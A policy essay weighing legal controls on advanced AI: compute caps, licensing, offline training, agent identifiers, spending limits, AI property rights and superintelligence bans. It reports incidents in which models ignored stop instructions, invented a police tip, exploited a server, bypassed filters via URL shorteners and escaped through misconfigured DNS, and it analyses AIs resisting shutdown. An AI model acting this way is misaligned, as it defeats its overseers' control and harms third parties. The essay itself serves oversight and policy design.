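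Romney's bill set the registration threshold for data centres at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a data centre of that size could complete a run of 10^26 operations, the bill's own threshold for models, in 29 days. A site half that size could do it in 58 days without having to register. The definition also covered only machines in one physical location, so a company that learned to train across several smaller sites could have stayed off the register.

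If a developer rents 50,000 chips from a cloud company, a register of chip owners lists only the cloud company. *Know-your-customer* rules, modelled on the identity checks that banks perform, are meant to identify the renters as well. As Bernabei and colleagues describe, Biden's 2023 order called for cloud providers to find out whether foreign customers were using American data centres to train AI. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs. It had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later.

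Romney's bill would have written such checks into a statute and extended them to companies that sell advanced chips. The seller or cloud provider would have had to record:

- the customer's name and, where relevant, internet address;
- the place where the customer would use the product;
- who ultimately owned the customer.

It would also have had to report customers or transactions that might threaten national security. These duties applied only to dealings with a "foreign person", and the bill counted any company organised under American law as a US person. A foreign developer could therefore have set up a subsidiary in Delaware and rented chips through it. The checks would also not have covered American developers, which is reasonable in a law about foreign adversaries but a flaw in one about dangerous models.

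Customer checks also make cloud companies monitor their customers for the government. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would verify the information, how they would keep it secure and whether collecting it would expose trade secrets. They propose that a regulator learn whether a training run had passed a threshold without seeing the training data. A cloud provider can estimate the size of a job from the number of chips and hours on the bill, so a rule limited to size need not require much more information than the provider's own accounts contain.

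### Licences, caps and liability

A licence requires the developer to get approval before it acts, and Romney's bill would have required something close to one. A company that wanted to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to test it, notify the new office and submit the results. The office could then have reviewed the model within 90 days and prohibited its release if the company had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

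But the bill did not itself require the company to wait for the answer. The Secretary of Commerce could have set timelines by regulation, but without such a regulation a company might have released its model on the day it sent the notice. The review also came after training, when the weights already existed and somebody could steal them.

Aguirre would require some developers to get approval before training. His scheme sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, in generality (the range of tasks they can do) and in intelligence, which he defines as matching human experts. He rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as strong only in intelligence. A developer could train either without permission, though it might have to show that the system was safe before releasing it. A developer would have to register before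 training a system strong in two of the three, and would need a national authority to approve a safety and security plan before training one strong in all three.

No licence would be available above 10^27 operations. Aguirre would first have the US executive branch ask companies not to begin any run that might exceed the limit. The request would go to every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips. Binding rules would follow, first in the United States and then by international agreement.

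Aguirre's cap would count all the computation that goes into a model's output, including data preparation, training, later fine-tuning and producing the answer. If a developer trained a small model on the answers of a big one (*distillation*), the big model's training would count too. Otherwise a company could build a forbidden model, distil it and sell the result as a small one. The developer would not have to count trial models that it had examined and discarded. This exemption is generous, since a company could learn a great deal from dozens of trials, each just below the cap.

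Aguirre's second cap limits a system's speed to 10^20 operations per second. A training cap alone would let a company run a permitted model at enormous speed, or run huge numbers of copies that worked together. His rule counts the computations that could have affected an output, so a million copies of an agent exchanging messages about one project would be counted together, but a million unrelated conversations would not. As a shortcut, he suggests using the total speed of the cluster that runs the model, but a popular chatbot could then break the limit just by having many customers.

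Together, the two caps would limit how long an agent could work on its own. If a company used 9 × 10^26 operations to train its model, it would have 10^26 left for running the model on any one piece of work. An agent running at the maximum permitted speed would use that up in about 12 days. The count would include earlier steps only back to the last point where a person had significantly changed the input, so an agent under close direction could run for longer than one left alone.

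For systems below the caps, Keep the Future Human relies heavily on liability. A person injured by a product often has to show that the maker was at fault, which is hard when nobody fully understands how the product works. For systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, Aguirre would impose *strict liability*, under which the developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. American law already applies this rule to explosives and wild animals. Liability would also be *joint and several*, meaning that everyone responsible for the system would be liable to the victim and would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

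A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability through a *safe harbour* by showing that its system was weak, narrow, unable to act much without a person, or safe and controllable. It could also qualify by using at least ten times less compute than the caps allow, so at most 10^26 operations in total and 10^19 per second. Credible estimates of both figures would be enough to qualify this way.

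The law would then allow a company to carry out a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, but if the company could not persuade an approved auditor that the system was safe, it and its insurers would have to decide whether to accept liability for any harm. Aguirre hopes that most companies would decide against the run, but a company might instead decide that a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it was too unlikely to plan for. He would also let judges halt an activity that clearly endangered the public. He concedes that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm, but proposes it because legislators could pass it quickly while an agency worked out detailed standards.

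### A freeze on data centres

A government could stop companies from building data centres for more chips, instead of limiting how they use the chips they have. Senator Sanders proposed this in March 2026 in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which would stop companies from building new AI data centres or upgrading existing ones from the day it became law.

Under the bill, a site counts as an AI data centre if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each or cooling systems that bring liquid to the components, which are both signs of AI hardware. A site also counts, whatever its electricity supply, if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale". The bill doesn't define that phrase, so a university with a two-megawatt cluster would not know whether it could replace its chips.

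Sastry and colleagues give the power draw of an eight-chip H100 system as 10.2 kilowatts, so 20 megawatts could run at most about 15,700 H100s, and fewer once cooling is included. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in under three weeks, one of 10^26 in about six months, and one of 10^27 in five years. The 20-megawatt limit is therefore low enough to affect leading developers and many smaller ones, and it becomes stricter as chips do more work for each unit of electricity.

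The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress had passed laws that ensured several things, at least one of which expressly ended it:

- The federal government would review and approve AI products before release, to make sure that they were safe and did not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
- Workers would share in the gains from AI, and policies would prevent it from displacing them from their jobs.
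- New data centres would not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment. They would receive no subsidies, create union jobs and need the consent of the communities they affected.

Only the first condition is about dangerous AI. If Congress passed an excellent safety law but could not agree on union labour, the pause on construction would continue. Including the other conditions may help to win votes, since far more people worry about their electricity bills than about limits on computation. But it would also make the length of the pause depend on disputes unrelated to whether anyone could control the next model.

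The freeze would leave existing machines running. A company that already had 100,000 suitable chips could still use them for 290 days and complete a run of 10^27 operations. It could also move chips from serving customers to training, and would have some reason to do so if it were short of new hardware. The bill would require the Department of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each site's water, energy, noise, wages and much else, but not on how many chips the site holds or what they compute. Sanders would also block exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

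A freeze usefully complements a cap because it slows growth in everyone's capacity, including that of companies that might cheat. On its own, it is a rather indirect way to prevent a dangerous training run.

### Where the number and the danger come apart

All these rules use a measurable quantity to stand in for a danger that nobody can measure directly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls such a quantity a *proxy* and examines how proxies fail. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40, but drivers can follow the limit and police can enforce it, so it is still better than a law that only tells people to drive safely. The article calls a rule *overinclusive* when it covers conduct its makers had no reason to restrict, and *underinclusive*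 when it misses conduct they meant to cover. A rule becomes *misspecified* when its proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose.

Scaling laws relate a model's compute to how well it guesses the next word. Compute is a weaker guide to the practical abilities that matter more to legislators, which can appear more abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until scores rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute the jump to the scoring, which gives no credit for nearly right answers, and think the underlying ability improves gradually. Even so, this may not help a regulator much, because an agent that almost manages to break into a power station is harmless and the next model may succeed.

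Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and argues that thresholds require more foresight about models' abilities than anyone has. Specialised models support her point, because one trained on genetic sequences might need far less compute than a general chatbot to help someone design a pathogen. To address this, Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousand times lower than its general one. A legislature would have to know which other specialised models are dangerous before it could set similar thresholds for them.

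Developers can also shape their work to fit the rule. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022, the company altered two of them to comply and sold those versions there. Starting in 1991, an earlier rule required American exporters to get permission to sell certain countries any computer above a set speed. By the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains, a limit on individual machines could no longer work. The government still kept such a limit until 2006.

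An AI developer could avoid a compute limit in similar ways, most simply by exploiting how compute is counted. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final main run, leaving out earlier tests and later fine-tuning. If a law counted compute this way, a company could move work from the main run to later stages. The EU's AI Act closes much of this gap by also counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

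A developer could also train a smaller model and use more compute to run it. Sastry and colleagues note that a system can generate many candidate answers in parallel and choose among them, which lets a small model match a larger one. A training threshold does not count this extra compute. Aguirre's limit on total compute per output does, but it requires much harder bookkeeping, because a regulator would have to know how much compute went into each answer as well as each model.

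### Moving the number and testing the model

Supporters of compute limits accept that any limit will become outdated, partly because better algorithms get more out of each operation, but they reply that the law can allow for updates. How well this works depends on who has the power to make them. Romney's bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to its definition at least every two years, but Congress would have had to enact them. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved or raise it if researchers found a way to guarantee safety.

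Agencies can act fast when they want to. The Commerce Department's rule against Nvidia's altered chips took effect within a week of its announcement in October 2023, but the announcement came a year after the original restrictions. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she would control the next redesigned chip "the very next day". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that legislatures require frequent reviews and let agencies update the rules quickly, though it notes that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. It also suggests stating a rule's purpose in its text. If a company split one enormous run into two that were each just legal, a court could then consider the limit's purpose as well as its literal wording.

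The other reply is to pair the threshold with tests of what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a filter that picks out the models worth a closer look. Officials can apply it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and it does not affect small companies and universities. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, an AI developer whose research lab Hooker led, suggests that governments complement thresholds with other ways of choosing models for scrutiny, adjust them over time and define more clearly how to count operations. Cohere has a commercial interest in these rules, but its suggestions are close to what defenders of thresholds already want.

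The filter argument is a good defence of thresholds but a much weaker defence of caps. A developer whose harmless model exceeds a threshold does some testing and paperwork and then carries on. A cap would prevent the same model from being built, so no test could show that it was harmless. A legislature could let developers apply for exemptions, but a cap with exemptions is a licensing system, and officials would again have to judge whether a company's evidence was good enough.

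Cohen worries that a capable agent may recognise a test and behave well until its release. Someone who shares this worry will prefer a cap on computing power, because a test result is poor evidence if the agent can influence it, and the agent's behaviour can't change the number of operations that the cap limits. However, a cap of 10^27 operations would also stop an enormous model that only forecasts the weather.

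## The case for legal limits on networks, money and property

Supporters of access limits want the law to control what an AI system can reach and pay for, whatever its size. This is because an enormous model that only forecasts the weather doesn't need a bank account or a login to other people's computers, while a much smaller model that has both can do a good deal of damage.

Incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 show that even a small model can misuse internet access. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models, submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step. In a separate run, a model filled in a police tip form with invented information and sent it, but the tip ended up in a spam filter. A more capable model,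 Claude Mythos Preview, ran into an error in a scientific tool on a university's website, found a flaw in a script there and used it to run commands on the server. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal. All three incidents required a connection to live websites.

Access also affects how long a system could keep itself running. A copy that escaped from its developer would need chips and electricity. To buy them, it would need money, a bank account and a supplier willing to deal with it. It could also break into a data centre and use the chips and electricity there, in which case rules about bank accounts would not stop it and limits on its network connection would matter much more.

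Limiting an agent's access to resources also makes it less useful, so legislators have to decide when a system may have access and how much. Strict limits are easiest to impose before the system has any customers.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes how the company now trains its most capable models without internet access. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said it had already removed live access before 20 September, when a model got out through misconfigured DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. The company paused frontier training, strengthened the barriers and resumed on 1 October.

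OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world", a stored and indexed copy of web pages, to replace internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that agents still get browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code, so they can practise using the web without accessing live websites. They may communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI accepts that live access helps teach a model to browse, but it also gives a capable agent with the wrong goals a chance to affect systems outside the company's control, as IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports. The company therefore wants the boundary between its agents and the internet to withstand even "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". An instruction to stay offline would not meet that standard, because an agent could ignore it.

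The policy covers training and "most evaluation", so some tests may still use the live internet. According to Business Standard, OpenAI also kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication after the Hugging Face breach, but its own red-teaming agents then found weaknesses in almost all of these services. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

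A bigger limitation is that the policy stops applying once employees start using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, employees can give an internally deployed model wider internet access, along with access to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's training, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. OpenAI has reason to be strictest during research, since a model in development may not have finished its safety training. Still, the developer in the running example could train its shopping agent on imitation stores and let employees try it on real ones the day after training ended.

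Anthropic had announced its own restriction on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI. It limited live internet access across its internal evaluations, and moved some public evaluations offline or dropped them. According to the Tribune, the restriction applied to evaluations, and Anthropic was still reviewing its training environments and its internal use of agents.

Anthropic and OpenAI will each decide for themselves when to restore access, and neither has given a condition that an outsider could check. Anthropic will keep its restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. OpenAI will wait until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that OpenAI did not say what those safeguards would be.

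### Writing the practice into law

The EU's AI Act and the FRONTIER Act both leave this decision to the developer. IANS reports that Anthropic's disclosures prompted the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems, but a company can do that without taking them offline.

A statute would have to define the boundary, and the exceptions are the difficult part. Metrics and logs only need to travel outward, so a company could send them through hardware that can physically pass data in only one direction. Authentication needs a reply, so the company would have to run that service inside the boundary or justify a two-way connection. An inspector could compare the approved list of connections with those in the building, but might miss a software flaw that opens an unintended route.

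The law would also need a rule for lifting the restriction. OpenAI now includes large-scale attacks by its own agents in its *safety cases*, the arguments it uses to decide whether training and evaluation can go ahead securely. A regulator could require such a case before a company reconnected anything, and could have outsiders carry out the attacks. But the regulator would then have to judge the evidence, which is what makes controlled development hard to enforce. A flat prohibition on live connections during training would avoid that judgement, but it might stay in force long after researchers had solved the problem.

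Legislators could copy another of OpenAI's measures more easily. According to IT之家, the company has a "Control Room" that can halt further model output from research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team writing its own shutdown procedure. A law could set a maximum time for halting output and have an inspector measure it.

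The competitive argument for binding rules is strong here. In August, OpenAI said that securing its research environments had caused great cost and delays. A rival that trained on the live web would avoid much of that cost and delay, and its agent might be better at browsing.

### Identity papers for an agent

A shopping agent needs live access to the web, because a stored copy would have outdated prices and could not send orders to shops. Once the agent has customers, the law has to limit it through the websites and businesses it deals with, and they first need to know that it is an AI agent.

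*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors, proposes giving an identifier to each running *instance* of an AI system, such as one chat session, as well as to the model behind it. Aviation works similarly, with a registration number for each aircraft as well as a name for its type. The identifier would lead to information such as the system's safety certificates and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and his co-authors think identifiers are most warranted for systems that can have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people.

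*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and others, describes identifiers as part of a larger set of tools outside the agent. Some of these tools would attribute an agent's actions to a person or company. Others would shape how agents interact, or detect harmful actions and help reverse them. A shop can check an identifier and cancel an order, even though it cannot check how a developer trained its model.

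Suppose the company in the running example has a million customers, and a shop receives 10,000 false orders overnight. If each order carried an identifier, the shop could send the identifiers to the company, which could check whether the orders came from one customer or from a fault affecting thousands. A public register might show only the developer, the model and an emergency contact. The company would keep the customers' names and disclose them when legally required, much as a number plate identifies a car without showing the owner's name. Without that protection, someone who sent an agent to read about an illness would reveal their identity to every website it visited.

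The scheme has a serious gap, because an agent can browse without showing an identifier, and its requests may look like those of a person using an ordinary browser. Websites would have to distinguish unidentified agents from people in order to refuse them. The obvious way is to make people prove that they are human, so a rule meant for software could end up requiring identity checks for everybody. A legislature could limit this by requiring identifiers only for consequential steps, such as paying, opening an account or submitting an official form, and not for ordinary reading. Someone running an open-weight model at home could still omit the identifier, but the agent would then have trouble making purchases.

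### Permission lists and who can enforce them

An identifier helps people find whoever is responsible after something goes wrong. A *permission list* is meant to prevent harm by naming the websites an agent may visit and what it may do there. The shopping agent might be allowed to read the pages of approved shops and place orders, but not to open accounts, message strangers or upload programs.

Anthropic's incidents suggest how to write such a list. Some of its models used URL-shortening services to get around the limits on their web tools. A shortened address forwards the visitor to a different one, so a filter that checks only the first address can let an agent through to a forbidden site. A sound rule would therefore require the filter to check the final destination. Haiku 4.5's unwanted form shows that a list of websites is not enough on its own, because a system can take a forbidden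 action on a page it is allowed to read.

The best place for the filter is the data centre where the agent runs. The developer or its cloud provider can send all of the agent's traffic through a gateway that rejects anything not on the list. Internet service providers are worse placed to do this because most web traffic is encrypted. They can usually see which site a household is visiting, but not whether a person or a program is visiting it. A law that made providers look for agents would involve a lot of surveillance and find few agents. It would be more practical to require them to disconnect a named server when a court or agency orders it.

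### Accounts, ceilings and the person who answers for them

Banks already have to verify who opens an account. A payment rule for AI agents could build on this by requiring a separate card or sub-account for each agent, in the name of a person or company responsible for it. The bank would enforce a spending limit and a list of permitted sellers. Its computer would decline any transaction that broke either restriction, whatever the agent argued.

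Suppose a customer gives the shopping agent $500 a month, and renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour. If the agent spent everything on compute, it would get 250 chip-hours, enough to run an unauthorised copy of itself for about ten hours if the model needs 24 chips. But a million such agents could spend $500 million a month, which at the same price would rent more than 340,000 chips around the clock. If many copies worked together, they could rent more hardware than the company used to train the model, even though each had a modest spending limit.

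Leaving cloud companies off the list of permitted sellers would solve most of this problem for a shopping agent. For agents that need to rent computers, the law could also set a combined spending limit for all copies of a model. No single bank could enforce that limit, because customers use different banks. The developer or the card networks would have to track the total.

A spending ceiling does not stop an agent from taking things without paying. Anthropic found models using browser settings and access tokens, which are digital keys to an account or service, to retrieve information that normally costs money. Agents could also avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, since software can create its own wallet without an identity document and then receive and send funds. Governments can regulate the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars and the cloud companies that accept it, but they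 have much less control over payments between private wallets.

The rule that a human must answer for each account should also specify how liability is divided between customer and developer. If the customer pays for everything the agent does, the developer has less reason to fix the agent's faults, but if the developer pays, customers can be careless about the permissions they grant. It would be fairer to hold customers liable for purchases within the permissions they set and the developer liable when the agent exceeds them. For the most capable agents, Aguirre's joint and several liability would protect victims better.

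Some people would lend their names to accounts they never looked at, as some already do for shell companies. Limiting the number of agents per person would make this more expensive, as would requiring that the named person be able to suspend the agent and receive notice of unusual spending.

### Laws that deny AI systems personhood

A legal person, such as a human or a company, can own property, make contracts and sue. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, objects and parts of the natural environment. A 2024 Utah law stops government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

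As introduced in September 2025, Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, including financial accounts and intellectual property. It would also bar them from marrying and from serving as company directors, officers or managers. Responsibility for harm would fall on the people and organisations behind the system. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before its session ends in December 2026.

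Laws like these would hardly affect the shopping agent, because it buys things on behalf of its customer, who then owns them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. An agent can therefore spend someone else's money without having any rights of its own.

The laws matter more for the future. They prevent courts from gradually extending personhood to AI, as judges once did for companies, and Ohio's bill would make it harder for a developer to blame its software for an injury. But an AI system could get many of the benefits of ownership through a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving no human members. A ban on AI personhood does not clearly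 prevent this, since the legal person is the company. Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers would help, but a human manager could still sign whatever the program recommended.

An agent can also spend money it doesn't own. If it has the password to a rich person's account, it can make payments even though the money legally belongs to that person.

### Reserving energy for people

The economist Noah Smith has proposed a resource limit for a different reason. In a 2024 post on his blog Noahpinion, he discussed the fear that people could become economically obsolete, as horses did, and argued that one simple regulation could prevent this by reserving resources for human use. Energy is the clearest example of such a resource. Smith doubts that anyone can know what a model can do before it is trained, so he is sceptical of laws that expect companies to know. A rule about energy would not depend on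 such predictions.

The proposal builds on the economic idea of *comparative advantage*, which explains why a worker who is worse at everything can still find work. Suppose an AI system uses one unit of energy a day and can either write 100 pages of legal documents or teach 10 lessons in that time. A person can write 8 pages or teach 8 lessons in a day. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 pages of writing for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only one, so the person has the comparative advantage in teaching.

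Both sides gain if they exchange five pages for each lesson. The AI spends the day writing 100 pages and trades 40 of them for the person's 8 lessons, leaving it with 60 pages and 8 lessons. If it had taught those lessons itself, it would have had time to write only 20 pages. The person receives 40 pages, five times as many as they could have written. The trade helps both sides because the AI's time is limited. If its owner could add chips without limit, the AI could write the pages and teach the lessons too.

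The difficulty comes when people and machines need the same scarce resource. Suppose the person also needs one unit of energy a day, for food, heating and everything else. Ignoring the cost of chips, the AI's owner would pay nearly 100 pages for another unit, because the AI could produce 100 pages with it. The person can earn at most 80 pages a day from teaching 8 lessons, because above 10 pages a lesson the owner would use the AI to teach instead. The person therefore can't afford to live, despite still having a comparative advantage in teaching. A market will send the energy to the machine because it can produce 10 lessons with each unit, compared with the person's 8.

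A reserve would set aside one unit of energy for each person and forbid AI companies to bid for it. People would then buy energy at a price that depended on what other people could pay, and could live on what they earned from teaching. In this example, the economy would give up two lessons per person per day, which seems a small loss if it keeps everyone alive.

A government could also tax the AI's owners and give people the money to buy energy. Energy would then go to whoever could use it most productively, and people could decide what to buy. But if better AI raised the price of energy tenfold, the payments would have to rise as much, and legislators would have to stand up to very rich companies for each increase. A reserve would still supply the same amount of energy. It would also need less protection if energy became so plentiful that AI companies no longer outbid households for it.

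The law would have to cover more than household electricity. An AI company that built its own gas-fired power station would not take electricity from the grid, but it would still compete with everyone else for gas. Similarly, a solar developer can outbid a farmer for farmland.

A reserve offers rather little protection against a dangerous system. The 100,000 chips in the running example would draw about 130 megawatts before cooling if they were H100s. A law that limited the AI industry to 10 gigawatts would leave enough power for nearly 80 such clusters. The industry would be smaller than it might have been, but any one company could still carry out a very large training run and connect the resulting model to the internet.

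### The case for giving AI systems property

Salib and Goldstein (2024) use comparative advantage to argue for nearly the opposite policy. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, they propose that the law should let highly capable, autonomous AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring certain basic lawsuits for injury. They want these rights in order to keep humans safe, and their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

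The argument starts with a system whose goals conflict with those of people. People will want to turn it off or reprogram it, because it uses up valuable resources and does nothing they want. The system has a reason to resist, since it can't reach its goal if someone shuts it down. Its resistance gives people more reason to act quickly, which gives the system more reason to strike first. The result is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

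Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing more to lose. They also reject giving it a right not to be switched off, because people could not credibly promise to respect that right and it would benefit the AI only at people's expense. Trade, by contrast, benefits both sides. People might give the AI computing power to use as it liked in return for a cure for a cancer. No court could enforce a treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other, since after a breach there might be nobody left to bring a case. Small bargains are easier to enforce, and each one gives both sides a reason to make another.

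Some invented payoffs show how this could work. Each number is what one side receives, depending on what the other side does.

| | If the other side keeps the peace | If the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4 | 1 |
| Keep the peace without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Keep the peace and trade | 8 | 0 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 8, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade can therefore sustain peace once both sides trust it, but doesn't create that trust. Salib and Goldstein rely on many small exchanges over a long period, which could build trust if neither side could win outright in the meantime.

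The energy example shows a more serious problem, which is that an AI could gain more by taking people's resources than by trading with them. A person can sell the AI 8 lessons a day, but if the AI took the person's unit of energy, it could produce 10 lessons and pay nothing. Salib and Goldstein say that the incentives for peace fail only when people no longer have any meaningful comparative advantage. In the example, however, the person still has a comparative advantage in teaching, and the AI would still gain from an attack. Comparative advantage makes trade better than no dealings at all, but not better than theft. The person is protected by what the AI would lose by attacking, and that loss could shrink as the AI became more capable.

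Their historical evidence has the same weakness. They point out that countries that depend on each other economically are less likely to go to war. That may be true on average, but the European powers traded heavily with one another and still went to war in 1914. Those powers were also roughly matched in strength, so each could expect a war to be damaging.

Salib and Goldstein's argument about deterrence is stronger. An AI system that owns something can lose it, so a court could fine it for buying weapons, running influence campaigns or improving its own cognitive design. The court would have to know which copy had acted and where its money was. A system that could copy itself and move its savings to a private wallet would be hard to fine. The proposal therefore needs identifiers and supervised accounts at least as much as supporters of access limits do.

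It also makes Smith's reserve more important. If AI systems could own money, they could bid for energy and land without needing a human owner's approval. A legislature could try the idea by letting AI systems hold money but forbidding them to buy energy or land.

If Salib and Goldstein are wrong, their mistake would be hard to undo, because AI systems would by then own property they could use to resist repeal. A cautious legislature could test the main idea without granting ownership. American law already lets people leave money in trust for a pet's care. A human trustee spends the money, and a court can step in if the trustee misuses it. An AI system's work could likewise earn it funding for particular purposes, with a trustee holding the money and refusing to pay for anything on a prohibited list. The system would have something to gain by cooperating, while a person would still control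 the account.

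## The case for prohibition

Supporters of prohibition doubt that a trustee, a spending limit or a network filter could restrain a system that outthinks the people who run it, so they want the law to forbid anyone to build one. The ban would cover artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Most supporters would still allow today's chatbots and specialised scientific models.

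### Why precautions would not be enough

Nobody has shown how to ensure that a system far more capable than people would pursue the goals its makers intend, or how to control it if it pursued others. Every precaution in controlled development depends on people noticing a fault and correcting it, and a superintelligent system might be able to hide the fault and prevent the correction. Aviation became safe because investigators studied each crash and engineers changed later aircraft. People could not learn that way from an accident in which they permanently lost control of an AI system.

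Even very good precautions might not protect people for long. Suppose each superintelligent system had only a 1% chance of permanently escaping control. If companies built 50 of them and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 40%. Each company would weigh a 1% risk from its own system against a large profit.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, makes the strongest version of the argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training rewards a model for behaving well without determining why it does so. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners with almost no energy. A superintelligent system might likewise end up with goals that matched its makers' wishes only during training,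 and it would have reason to take resources from people and stop them from interfering.

The comparison with evolution is imperfect, because developers can examine a model, change its training and try again. Many of them hope to learn how to control AI from weaker systems before they build stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method can work on every system too weak to overpower people and then fail on the first one that is strong enough. The two sides disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over, and nobody can settle this by experiment without building the dangerous system. Someone who is unsure has a good reason to wait, since people can end a delay but may be unable to undo a loss of control. However, people may die during the delay from diseases that superintelligence would have cured.

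Supporters also think a ban would be easier to follow than graded duties. An engineer with doubts about a project would only need to know whether her employer was trying to build superintelligence, whereas under the FRONTIER Act she would have to judge whether the project's expected benefits outweighed a catastrophic risk. Investors would have little reason to finance a product that nobody could legally sell, and companies would have less reason to race if succeeding would send their executives to prison.

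Some people inside the industry agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the "most likely outcome" of the current path was an existential catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and supports a ban because "we shouldn't be playing such games".

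### How long a ban should last

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. People who disagree about much else could sign it partly because it is short and doesn't specify how governments would enforce the ban or who would decide when its conditions had been met.

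MIRI also expects the ban to end. It wants to stop the premature creation of superintelligence and would let development resume once people could manage the risks. ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build the institutions to handle it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no end point, although a later Congress could repeal it.

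A conditional ban fits the argument from ignorance better than a permanent one, because that argument no longer holds if researchers learn how to control these systems. But a conditional ban gives companies a reason to keep announcing that they have learned how. If "broad scientific consensus" were decided by a vote of experts, many of the voters would work for companies that wanted to resume development. A permanent ban avoids that pressure, but it forbids safe systems along with dangerous ones.

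### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Both bills were still in committee in the autumn and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

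The sponsors argue that AI companies have already accepted the principle of stopping. In their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they point out that Meta and OpenAI each promised to halt development if they could no longer proceed safely, and claim that no company has taken meaningful steps to honour such promises. OpenAI did pause its frontier training later that month, but it decided for itself when to resume.

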